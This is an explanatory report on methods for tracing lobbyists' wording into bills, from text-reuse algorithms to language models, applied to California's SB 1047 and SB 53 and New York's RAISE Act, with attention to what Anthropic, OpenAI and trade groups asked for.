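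In the best-known search, a two-year investigation, USA TODAY and the Arizona Republic worked with the Center for Public Integrity to compare nearly a million bills, most of them from 2010 to October 2018, with more than 2,100 model texts. Their program considered a pair only if the two documents shared a keyword such as "guns" and a run of six words, after reducing words like "walked" and "walking" to their root. It then scored the pair out of 100, based on the length of the longest shared run and the number of shared runs of at least five and at least ten words.

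The investigation counted more than 10,000 copied bills, all with scores of 80 or higher. The reporters estimated that another 10,000 bills below 80 were probably copies too. They chose the cutoff out of caution, which is reasonable for a newspaper that is about to name legislators, but it makes the published figure a minimum. They also acknowledged that their list of model texts was far from complete and that the program would not flag a legislator who copied an idea in different words. Joe Walsh, who helped create the Detector, reviewed the scoring and praised it as clear and easy to explain, but his praise does not show how often it was right.

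A search can only find copies of documents that the researchers have. For *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015) had nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group, without which most of the borrowing they found would have been very hard to identify. They trained a classifier in two stages to recognise state bills that shared either the specific language of a proposal or its underlying concepts. They estimated that legislators derived 10,370 bills from the proposals between 1995 and 2013 and enacted 1,573 of them. These were about 0.8 percent of all bills introduced and about 0.7 percent of all new laws, so bills based on the proposals were no more likely than others to pass.

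The copying was most common in legislatures with few staff, short sessions and part-time members. California's legislature is full-time and well staffed, so a program is less likely to find wholesale copying there. Even if a sponsor wrote much of SB 1047's first draft, a search could not detect it, because no memo or draft from before February 2024 is public for comparison.

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) also applied the method, comparing 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions with two model bills, one from the software company Workday and one from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. A Senate bill, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, was very similar to the Lawyers' Committee's model. Fewer bills resembled Workday's model in 2025 than in 2024.

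This method is good for finding bills worth reading but too coarse to trace individual clauses. Pham and colleagues used only the latest version of each bill, so a provision that lawmakers had added and then removed, such as SB 1047's pricing rules, would not appear. They also trimmed the 245 bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around AI-related keywords, which left 23 percent of the text on average.

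### Shared sources and the direction of copying

When two states pass nearly identical laws, one may have copied the other, or both may have copied an interest group. Garrett and Jansa (2015), in *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks*, tried to distinguish these possibilities for laws limiting insurance coverage for abortion and "Stand Your Ground" laws on self-defence. For each policy, they compared every enacted law with the others and with interest groups' model bills, then built a network by linking each state to the text its law most resembled. An interest group was at the centre of both networks.

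They measured resemblance by cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs and ignores the order of the words. If a and b are the lists of word counts for two texts, the similarity is

Σ aₖbₖ ÷ (√Σ aₖ² × √Σ bₖ²)

The score runs from 0, for texts with no words in common, to 1, for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defence law scored 0.948 against the model bill of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group of legislators and businesses, and entire passages were identical. Anthropic's six words and the bill's clause on keeping the protocol score about 0.40, but those words would have almost no effect on the score for the whole letter and the whole bill.

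The Oklahoma match is strong evidence of copying but weaker evidence about the original source. Jansa and Garrett (2015) point out in *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* that ALEC promoted its model after Florida adopted a similar law in early 2005. A state that copied ALEC was probably also using Florida's ideas, and perhaps its words. Garrett and Jansa also chose two policies that groups were known to have promoted through model bills, so their result can't show how often states copy interest groups in general. *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, which tracked bans on conversion therapy and on gender-affirming care, found extensive borrowing from interest groups and other states. Interest groups were more central to the spread of the bans on gender-affirming care.

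SB 1047's list of customer records for cloud companies to keep has the same problem. It would match both Trump's order and Biden's, and only the bill's other borrowings suggest that Biden's was the source.

Even with only two documents, the direction of copying may be unclear. It was clear for the Affordable Care Act. The bill that became the Act was a six-page measure on mortgages until the Senate replaced its text, so the wording of earlier health bills can't have been copied from it. But most bills are public for months before they pass, and drafters of other bills may copy from them. Wilkerson and colleagues found about 44,000 alignments above their cutoff in the whole Congress. They had 3,860 left when they kept only matches between newly introduced bills and later laws, and 2,474 after they removed boilerplate and repetitive subjects such as tariffs and land transfers. They said copying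 in the other direction was still possible, because the bill that became law might have been public first.

### Comparing lobbyists' letters with amendments

Amy McKay, a political scientist at the University of Exeter, studied the same health reform as Wilkerson and colleagues. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, she compared the written preferences of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee. This is similar to matching Anthropic's letter with SB 1047, but on a larger scale. She used plagiarism software along with other methods, and *Fundraising for Favors* (2018) reports finding similar and even identical language.

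McKay also knew which lobbyists had hosted fundraising events for the senators. Her conference paper, *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, estimated that committee members were four times as likely to introduce requests from lobbyists who had hosted events for them as requests from others who had lobbied the committee. She called her findings the strongest statistical evidence she had seen of lobbyists influencing legislative policy.

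Identical language in a dated letter and a later amendment is good evidence that the senator's office used the group's words, unless both took them from somewhere else. It is weaker evidence that the group persuaded the senator, who might have already wanted the change and used the lobbyist's draft to save time. Lobbyists also tend to raise money for senators who agree with them, so the fundraising figure has the same problem, although it is more informative than matching words alone because it compares groups that hosted events with groups that didn't. The amendments were only proposals, so a match doesn't mean the group's wording became law.

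*Statutes and Special Interests* takes the same approach to testimony. It compares what 2,137 witnesses said about 108 bills on Native American affairs, from two Congresses about two decades apart, with the amendments that members proposed. It also finds identical language and concludes that advocacy groups persuaded legislators. The safer conclusion from both studies is that some groups supplied text that legislators were willing to offer.

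### Recognising the same request in different words

To find a paraphrase, a program has to compare meanings. One way is to use a language model to convert each sentence into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then calculates the cosine similarity of two sentences' lists, the same measure Garrett and Jansa applied to word counts.

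Embeddings that have not been fine-tuned on legal text are often too crude to identify borrowed wording. *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024) tested several on US bills and found that two bills on the same topic were only somewhat more similar than two on different topics. Further training on pairs of bills made the difference much larger. Letters about SB 1047 are all on the same topic, so embeddings without this training would probably rate most of them as similar to most of the bill.

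Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, trained language models for this task. Human coders sorted 4,721 pairs of bill subsections from the 2009–2010 Congress into five categories, with high agreement (average kappa 0.81). The researchers trained the models on 70 percent of these pairs and on 10,000 artificial pairs, made by deleting, inserting and replacing words in real subsections. The table gives the best model's results on pairs not used in training. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

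| Category | Meaning | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | No difference | 96.9 |
| Almost identical | Small changes that leave the policy nearly the same | 77.6 |
| Related | More than half of the text in common | 76.3 |
| Partially related | Less than half in common, perhaps one or two ideas | 51.9 |
| Unrelated | No shared policy | 97.1 |

The average is 79.9. The Smith-Waterman algorithm, with the settings Wilkerson and colleagues used, reached 37.7. Their earlier results work out to a higher F1, about 78, because they only had to separate shared ideas from everything else. A single alignment score does not distinguish well between the five degrees of similarity here.

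The trained model's lead also shrank on a new task. Kim and colleagues tried both methods on 1,091 pairs of sections that Wilkerson's team had labelled, and the language model was 52.4 percent accurate, compared with 42.8 percent for Smith-Waterman. The weakest category, "partially related", matters most for lobbying. It would usually be the right label for a company's request, which often affects a few words of a long clause, like the five-year period. The human coders also agreed least often on this category.

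Two texts can also score as similar in meaning when they disagree. In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) found a similarity of 0.904 between a speech supporting a data-transfer agreement with the United States and a lobby group's paper opposing it. A pair that agreed, about a European pension scheme, scored only slightly higher, at 0.916. To catch such cases, they added a second model that predicts whether one text contradicts another. Any search of the SB 1047 letters would need a similar check, since Anthropic and the bill's supporters wrote about whistleblowers in much the same terms while asking for opposite changes.

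Amendments are hard to compare directly with lobbyists' position papers because an amendment may replace one word, while a position paper argues for a policy. Suresh and colleagues therefore gave a language model the old and new wording of each amended article and asked it to write a sentence that a lobbyist who wanted the amendment might have written. They then compared the generated sentences with summaries of 48,970 position papers from 2,558 groups.

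The model handled small edits well, correctly describing a change from "shall" to "should" as turning a requirement into a recommendation. But its output contained fabricated details when an amendment deleted or added a whole article, so the study used only the 88,853 amendments that modified existing text, out of nearly 105,000. That would have excluded requests like Anthropic's on pricing. *Large Language Models for Text Reuse*, a newer project on legislative amendments in Spain, uses language models partly because older methods can't handle amendments that only name an article to delete.

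Nobody has a list of which European lobbies influenced which members, so Suresh and colleagues checked their links against two substitutes, whether a member and a group had retweeted each other and whether they had met, though the meetings took place in the following parliamentary term. They measured success by the chance that a pair with a known link would score higher than a pair without one, where guessing gives 0.5. Comparing amendments with position papers scored 0.773 for meetings and 0.704 for retweets.

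A simple baseline ignored the content of the texts and multiplied the number of amendments a member had proposed by the number of papers a group had published. It scored 0.724 for meetings and 0.646 for retweets, because active members tend to meet active lobbies. Using the content of the texts added only about five or six points.

The links are also too uncertain to use one by one. At the cutoff that Suresh and colleagues chose for comparing speeches and papers, the program found 32.5 percent of the pairs linked by a retweet and also flagged 5 percent of the pairs that weren't. The 666 members and 1,676 groups with Twitter accounts made about 1.1 million possible pairs, and 8,754 of them were linked by a retweet. So roughly one flagged pair in twenty had a retweet link. Many of the others may have shared a view without retweeting each other, and a small manual check found few bad matches.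 Even so, Suresh and colleagues published results only for groups of members and lobbies, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, and said that a link did not imply influence.

### Newer language models

The models in these tests are now several generations old, and current ones are much better at reading legal text. *From Debate to Statute* (Bosley, Esterling and Park, 2026) used a language model to connect congressional testimony with changes to a nuclear waste bill. The model grouped scattered edits into policy changes and picked out the testimony relevant to each. It then scored every statement from 0 to 3 for how early the speaker raised the issue, how much the statement added and how closely it matched the new text. Testimony mostly corresponded to technical changes, and it matched them more often in how a witness described the problem than in exact wording.

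This is closer than any alignment score to what a human reader does with Anthropic's letter. But it covers one bill and one hearing, and Bosley and colleagues say the method still needs systematic validation. The timing score shows who raised an issue first at the hearing, but somebody else may have raised it privately months before.

Kim (2025) used language models to estimate, from federal lobbying reports, which side interest groups took on bills in seven Congresses. This method would help with the main gap in lobbying records, but it needs text that California's forms don't provide.

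Language models also introduce a new kind of error, because they may reproduce an answer from their training data. *Large Language Models* (2024) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 congressional bills and asked it to finish them. It completed at least one, about the cleanup of polluted land, word for word. Many articles credited Anthropic with the August amendments to SB 1047, so a model trained on those articles may report that Anthropic influenced a clause because journalists said so. The same study found that the labels models gave to congressional bills varied with the wording of the prompt, so a researcher could keep rephrasing the question until the model gave the preferred answer.

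### Checking a match

Anyone who claims that a bill copied a letter should first exclude any wording that was already in the bill. For laws with a long public history, Wilkerson and colleagues recommend looking only at text that changed after introduction and searching for sources that appeared before the change. That means comparing Anthropic's letter only with words that were new in the August text. This comparison excludes much of the clause on reasonable care, which was already in the bill, but includes the five-year period for keeping the protocol.

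The next step is to check how often the match would occur by chance. A researcher could collect record-keeping rules from California bills that Anthropic had nothing to do with and count how many use a five-year period. If 30 percent do, someone who started at even odds that the drafter had used the letter could, by Bayes' rule, be at most about 77 percent confident after seeing the match. If only 5 percent do, that limit rises to about 95 percent. The count would take an afternoon and would be more informative than an alignment score. The same comparison works for longer phrases and would quickly identify stock legal language.

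The cutoff needs to be set before anyone looks at the results. With a cutoff of 4 points, the five-year match counts, but so does any pair of passages that both contain "of the". If the cutoff is 100, the letter appears to have had no effect on the bill. Someone who tries several cutoffs and reports the most convenient one can reach either conclusion. Wilkerson and colleagues guarded against this by repeatedly fitting their model to 2,900 of the hand-labelled pairs and testing it on the other 500. DSSG chose 100 after seeing which matches looked decent, and advised users worried about missing something to check lower scores too.

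People should then label a sample of pairs without knowing which organisation wrote the text or what score the program gave it. The sample has to include pairs below the cutoff so that it can reveal missed matches as well as false ones. If a language model does the labelling, hiding the names and dates also makes it harder for the model to draw on training data about the bill, though a distinctive clause may still identify the bill. Running several versions of the prompt and reporting how often they agree gives some idea of how stable the labels are.

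When the wording alone can't show whether one text drew on another, outside evidence sometimes can. Representative Carolyn Maloney wrote on her website that she and Senator Jeff Merkley had got a provision of their own bill, on breaks for nursing mothers, into the health reform law, which confirmed the match that the program had found. For SB 1047, Anthropic's August letter can be used to partly check a program's results. The program is wrong if it marks as adopted any request that the letter lists as unmet, however high the score. It is also wrong if it finds no adopted requests, since both Anthropic and Wiener said that there were some.

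## Following the text into SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

In 2024, lawmakers refused four of the fifteen changes Anthropic wanted in SB 1047. A year later, Wiener's next frontier AI bill, SB 53, included all four at least in part. It gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, left out the rules on identifying cloud customers, excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and protected fewer whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

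A researcher who stopped at SB 1047 would have recorded those four requests as failures. Following the text into later laws corrects that, but the causes of the later wording are harder to establish because many other people had a year to ask for the same things.

### What SB 53 kept from SB 1047

SB 1047 specified precautions for developers to take, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and follow their own. The right-hand column below comes from the text Newsom signed (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) and committee staff's summary of it.

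| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A system that "varies in its level of autonomy" | Same definition |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| CalCompute | 14-member consortium, "reasonable efforts" to use the University of California, no work without funding | Same |
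| Whistleblowers | Employees and many contractors; anonymous internal reporting | Only employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents; anonymous internal reporting kept |
| Safety plan | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework", with contents largely up to the developer |
| Harm | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or something comparably grave | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes |
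| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Penalties on developers | Up to 10 percent of computing costs, 30 percent for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Release ban, shutdown capability, audits, customer checks, supervisory board | Required | Dropped |

The kept passages came to SB 53 from SB 1047, but some are older, such as the 10^26 figure from Biden's executive order. SB 53 also requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, the period Anthropic had suggested in 2024 for safety protocols. Whoever drafted that clause in 2025 could have taken it from SB 1047, so its presence in SB 53 is not new evidence of Anthropic's influence.

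Legislative staff appear to have reused text too. The California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 2 version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), opens with a summary that lists a duty for operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. The rest of the analysis doesn't mention this duty. SB 1047 included it, so someone probably started from an old analysis of that bill and forgot to delete the line.

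SB 53 is also closer than SB 1047 to Anthropic's main proposal of 2024. Anthropic had wanted the state to act before a catastrophe only against companies that failed to publish or follow a safety plan, lied about it, or created an imminent danger. SB 53 penalises all but the last of these, along with failures to report incidents. But in return for lighter enforcement, Anthropic had proposed that courts consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding whether it was liable for a catastrophe. SB 53 has no such clause, although SB 1047 did.

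### The working group report as a source

SB 53 began as a much smaller bill. In April 2025, it contained only CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and nobody had registered opposition in time for the hearing, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Its three sponsors were Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group.

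After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. The group published its report on June 17, 2025. Three weeks later, Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Encode AI (2025) said the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations, and Wiener's office said much the same.

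The best support for this claim is a letter from the Secure AI Project, reproduced in another floor analysis by the California Legislature, that matches provisions of the bill with passages of the report. The experts recommended requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to do so, and SB 53 did both. They also discussed risks from models that companies use internally, which SB 53 covered. The project also acknowledges in the letter that some required parts of the safety plans came from a Stanford transparency index, and that the experts had not endorsed any bill.

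The sponsors had good reason to stress the connection, since Newsom had vetoed Wiener's last bill but would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice. Both sides therefore argued from the report. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups quoted it repeatedly to criticize SB 53, and they were right on one point.

That point was the revenue test. In July, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed limiting the bill to developers with more than $100 million in yearly revenue. Their analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), justified this with the experts' view that computing power was an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. But the experts had also warned against thresholds based on developer size, since a small company can build a dangerous model. The trade groups quoted that warning in September.

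The staff wrote that Anthropic had recently mentioned the $100 million threshold when describing its own transparency proposal, and they cited the company's July 7 post. No figure in the SB 1047 file is so clearly attributed to a company by an official source. By September 2 the threshold had risen to $500 million.

The rest of the July amendments made the bill stricter. They added outside audits starting in 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents, and lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee approved the bill despite renewed industry objections.

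### What the trade groups got in September

The bill lost its audit requirement over the summer but kept the 24-hour deadline and the lower casualty threshold. The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed it with amendments on August 29, and it was amended again on September 2 and 5. In the hearing transcript on CalMatters, privacy committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explained that the Assembly sent the bill back to her committee because the changes were so large.

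In their second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for that hearing on September 11, staff listed thirteen ways lawmakers had narrowed the bill since July, including removing audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They wrote that lawmakers made the changes to "address opposition concerns". Staff never explained the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 so directly.

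They did not name the opponents, but the complaints that the Chamber's coalition made in a letter of July 12 fit well.

| Complaint in July | September 5 text |
|---|---|
| The Attorney General could redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature |
| "Dangerous capability" overlaps with "catastrophic risk" | One definition instead of two |
| Harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" counts | Only harm from a single incident counts |
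| The definition should exclude publicly available information and contributions that aren't material | Both excluded |
| Developers must describe their plans "in specific detail" | Developers describe how they approach each subject |
| Contractors count as employees in the whistleblower rules | Contractors removed |
| Companies should be able to use existing model cards | A model card is enough if it has the required information |
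| The facts may not be known within 15 days | Developers may amend a report later |
| The bill should focus on risk, not company size | Revenue test kept and raised |
| Companies need 60 days to correct a violation | No right to correct violations |

The letter passes the timing test, and the matches are specific. Together with the staff's explanation, the timing and the matches are stronger evidence of the trade groups' influence than the August 2024 record is of Anthropic's. The coalition thanked lawmakers for the improvements but still opposed the bill unless amended.

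The group that requests a provision may not be the source of its wording. SB 53 excludes information that is publicly available "from a source other than a foundation model". The July 2024 version of SB 1047 had a similar exclusion for information accessible "from sources other than a covered model". The trade groups probably got the exclusion into SB 53, but the drafter seems to have taken its wording from SB 1047, which those groups had opposed.

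Several parties wanted contractors removed from the whistleblower protections. Anthropic had asked in 2024 for whistleblower rules that covered only direct employees. Sunny Gandhi of Encode said in the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team on whistleblowers because they feared bad publicity and leaks of trade secrets. The article, *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, is the most detailed attempt to find out who changed the bill.

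The reporters asked Wiener's office to name those involved, and it replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." The Senate Rules Committee released letters sent to committees but withheld communications with Wiener or his staff, as an exemption permits. Wiener's staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group in the coalition, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. That phrase could mean anything from explaining how companies run safety tests to supplying clauses.

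The article is less reliable on what the law does. It says that employees who report a danger before any harm has occurred are not protected, unless they predict a catastrophe. The signed text protects employees who report with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. This protection is narrower than the experts recommended, but it covers warnings made before any harm occurs.

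The thirteen changes were not all made at once, although staff presented them all as "recent amendments" in the California Legislature's floor analysis of the September 5 text. The September 2 version already had the $500 million threshold, and the staff's summary of that version repeated the July list of additions without the audits. The threshold and the removal of the audits therefore probably came out of the Appropriations Committee, several days before the cuts to whistleblower protection, which still covered contractors on September 2.

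### Who supported the final text

Anthropic was not on the list of supporters in July but was by September 11. It wrote that SB 53 would write into law practices that it and other leading companies already followed. OpenAI and Meta appear on neither list. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with state rules if they joined the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The signed law partly meets that request by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as the state's. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction but thought it needed work.

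The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53 throughout. The Chamber of Progress objected to a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that the bill had used in the spring but no longer contained. The group seems to have updated an old letter without removing that paragraph, which staff were still quoting in September. A researcher who dated the letter by that objection would place it before July, but the letter also discusses terms first added to the bill in July.

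Supporters were also slow to update their positions. The Signals Network, which represents technology whistleblowers, and the privacy group Oakland Privacy were on the September 11 list of supporters, but both later told the Public Press that they were unhappy with the narrowed protections. The staff had warned that some groups might not have had time to react to amendments printed late the week before.

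Encode, a sponsor, defended the result. Gandhi said his group took the companies' fears about trade secrets seriously and had sought a balance. The sponsors may therefore have agreed to some of the concessions, which a simple account of advocates against industry would leave out.

### Where the 15 days came from

The 15-day deadline looks like a clear case of delayed influence. Anthropic asked for it in a July 2024 letter, which was copied to Wiener. In August 2024, Anthropic complained again about the shorter deadline. Wiener's next bill with an incident-reporting rule had a 15-day deadline.

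However, no printed version of SB 53 records the change from 72 hours to 15 days. The bill had no incident reporting rule in the spring, and when the rule appeared on July 8, 2025, it already had a 15-day deadline. Someone chose 15 days before that version was printed, probably Wiener, his staff or the sponsors, and none of them has explained the choice in the official papers.

The experts' report is probably not the source of the 15-day deadline. It supplied the idea of mandatory reporting, but the passages that staff and the sponsors quoted contain no deadline. The trade groups looked for departures from the report to criticise, and never said that 15 days was one. They did not ask for 15 days either, but conceded in their letter that it might be reasonable and asked for more flexibility.

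European law is a much more likely source for the 15-day limit. The EU's AI Act gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The European Commission proposed the 15-day limit in 2021, and EU rules on medical devices use the same three periods. American drug companies also have 15 days to report serious and unexpected side effects. Anyone designing a reporting system in 2025 could easily have found the number without reading Anthropic's letter.

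Anthropic may also have taken the 15 days from the European law, which the EU published in final form on July 12, 2024, eleven days before the company wrote to the Assembly. If it did, and Wiener then took the number from Anthropic, both explanations are right. If Wiener and Anthropic each took it directly from the European law, the letter had no effect on the number.

The match with Europe is imperfect because the AI Act's 15-day rule is for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medicine. For the most powerful general-purpose models, which SB 53 regulates, the Act only requires reports "without undue delay".

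The European precedent weakens the inference that Anthropic's request influenced the 15-day deadline, as any second plausible source would. Bayes' rule can illustrate this with invented figures. Suppose a 15-day deadline had an 80 percent chance if the request carried weight and a 10 percent chance if it didn't. Someone who began at even odds should then be 89 percent confident that the request mattered. If the European precedent raises the 10 percent to 50 percent, that confidence falls to 62 percent.

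A memo or early draft from June 2025 could settle it. So might the replies to Wiener, who wrote to several companies that summer asking for suggestions, according to a Politico story cited by the Public Press. On the public evidence, Anthropic probably contributed to the longer deadline, at least by making Wiener aware that 72 hours was a problem, but the evidence that it supplied the new number is much weaker.

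The 24-hour deadline is much easier to trace. In July, the privacy committee's staff noted that New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill which had just passed the legislature there, required reports within 72 hours. They asked whether 15 days was fast enough in an emergency and whether the Attorney General was the right person to tell. Wiener agreed to an extra rule, and the staff printed a draft that gave developers 24 hours to alert whichever authority was "appropriate based on the nature of that incident". The law still contains that phrase, but not the draft's call for notice "as soon as practicable".

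New York's drafters almost certainly used SB 1047 when they wrote RAISE. In both bills, the 72-hour deadline ran from when a developer learned of an incident or of facts that gave it reason to believe one had occurred. Anthropic had failed to get that deadline removed from SB 1047 in 2024, and the staff's comparison made it an argument for tightening SB 53 in 2025.

Focusing on deadlines can also hide a bigger concession. The July 2025 text required developers to report any theft of a model's weights. The September 5 text required a report under that heading only if the theft resulted in death or injury. The deadline stayed at 15 days, but developers would have fewer events to report. For a company that cared mostly about how often it would have to file, this change mattered more than the extra twelve days.

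### New York's two texts

New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. The bill was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It included the 72-hour rule and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Even official comparisons of the two states' bills can cite an outdated text. In July, California's committee staff called mandatory audits "arguably the most significant difference" between RAISE and SB 53. In September, they repeated most of the comparison but left out the audits. Both analyses link to version A of the New York bill, although New York's legislature had passed a later version, B. The staff may have left out the audits because they discovered that they had been describing a superseded text.

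In December, Hochul sent legislators a proposed replacement. City & State New York, a political news outlet quoted by the Public Press, reported that the proposal deleted the whole bill and substituted language "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53". According to the same account, OpenAI and a super PAC called Leading the Future had lobbied her to align the bill with California's law. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded the super PAC.

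That was Hochul's opening position. The bill's sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise with her.

| Subject | RAISE as passed | SB 53 | Agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | More than $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
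| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty, first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Largest penalty, later violations | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million |

One way to measure the compromise is by how far each figure moved from RAISE as passed toward SB 53. If A is the figure in RAISE as passed, B the figure in SB 53 and C the agreed figure, the share of the gap closed is (A − C) ÷ (A − B). With penalties in millions of dollars, that share is (10 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or 100 percent, for a first violation and (30 − 3) ÷ (30 − 1), or 93 percent, for later violations. It is zero for the ordinary reporting deadline.

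The Public Press wrote that the sponsors had preserved RAISE's stronger accountability and liability provisions. That is true compared with California, where repeat violations carry no higher penalties than first ones. The sponsors did keep the deadline from the bill they had passed, but they gave up nine tenths of its penalties.

The compromise is easy to miss in the official record. In December 2025, Hochul signed the bill as the legislature had passed it, with an agreement that legislators would enact the negotiated changes separately, a common practice in New York. The text she signed therefore contains the old penalties.

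Lobbying records add little. Anthropic had registered in New York by the time of these negotiations, but registration doesn't show what the company wanted. Lobbying reports would not include Leading the Future's campaign spending. The press account is therefore the main evidence of who asked for California's text. The Public Press got that account secondhand, and it can't show that Hochul acted because OpenAI asked, since she may have wanted matching rules in the two states for her own reasons.

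### How reuse hides the person who asked

OpenAI's reported request to Hochul was unusual because it did not need to include any wording. Asking a governor to follow another state's law covers every clause that others negotiated there. If New York adopted SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, it also adopted exclusions that trade groups had sought in California, whether or not those groups raised them in New York.

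Under the strict definition of influence, the California coalition would deserve some credit for those clauses, because without its letter the text available for copying would have been different. But no New York letter or filing would show this, and a researcher there might credit the clauses' local supporters instead. A text-matching program would correctly identify SB 53 as the immediate source but would miss the coalition's letter behind it.

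Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. Suppose a researcher traces a clause in a later bill to SB 53, from there to SB 1047, and from there to a company's letter, and is 80 percent sure of each step. If the three judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

The number of bills to check is still small. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, counted about a dozen AI safety bills in nine states in 2025, out of 1,102 bills on AI. The versions described here differ enough that a few details can usually identify which one a new bill was based on.

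| Found in a later bill | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| "Covered model", with a duty to be able to shut it down | SB 1047 |
| "Safety and security protocol", with a 72-hour deadline | SB 1047 or RAISE as passed |
| $100 million in revenue, with audits from 2030 | SB 53, July 2025 |
| "Frontier AI framework", with a 15-day deadline | SB 53 as signed |
| $500 million in revenue, with a 72-hour deadline | New York's compromise |

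Combinations of phrases are more useful than single phrases for tracing text from one bill to another, since "10^26 operations" appears in nearly all of the bills. Shared mistakes are more useful still, because two drafters are unlikely to make the same one independently.

Finding which state's bill a provision came from only tells the researcher which state's papers to read next, and those papers may not show who proposed it. The $500 million revenue test, for example, is now in both states' rules. In California, it first appears in the version printed after the Appropriations Committee's August hearing. Staff later included it among the changes made for the opposition, but the trade groups' letters had argued against exempting smaller developers. A footnote to the $100 million figure it replaced names Anthropic, but nobody is named for the $500 million figure.
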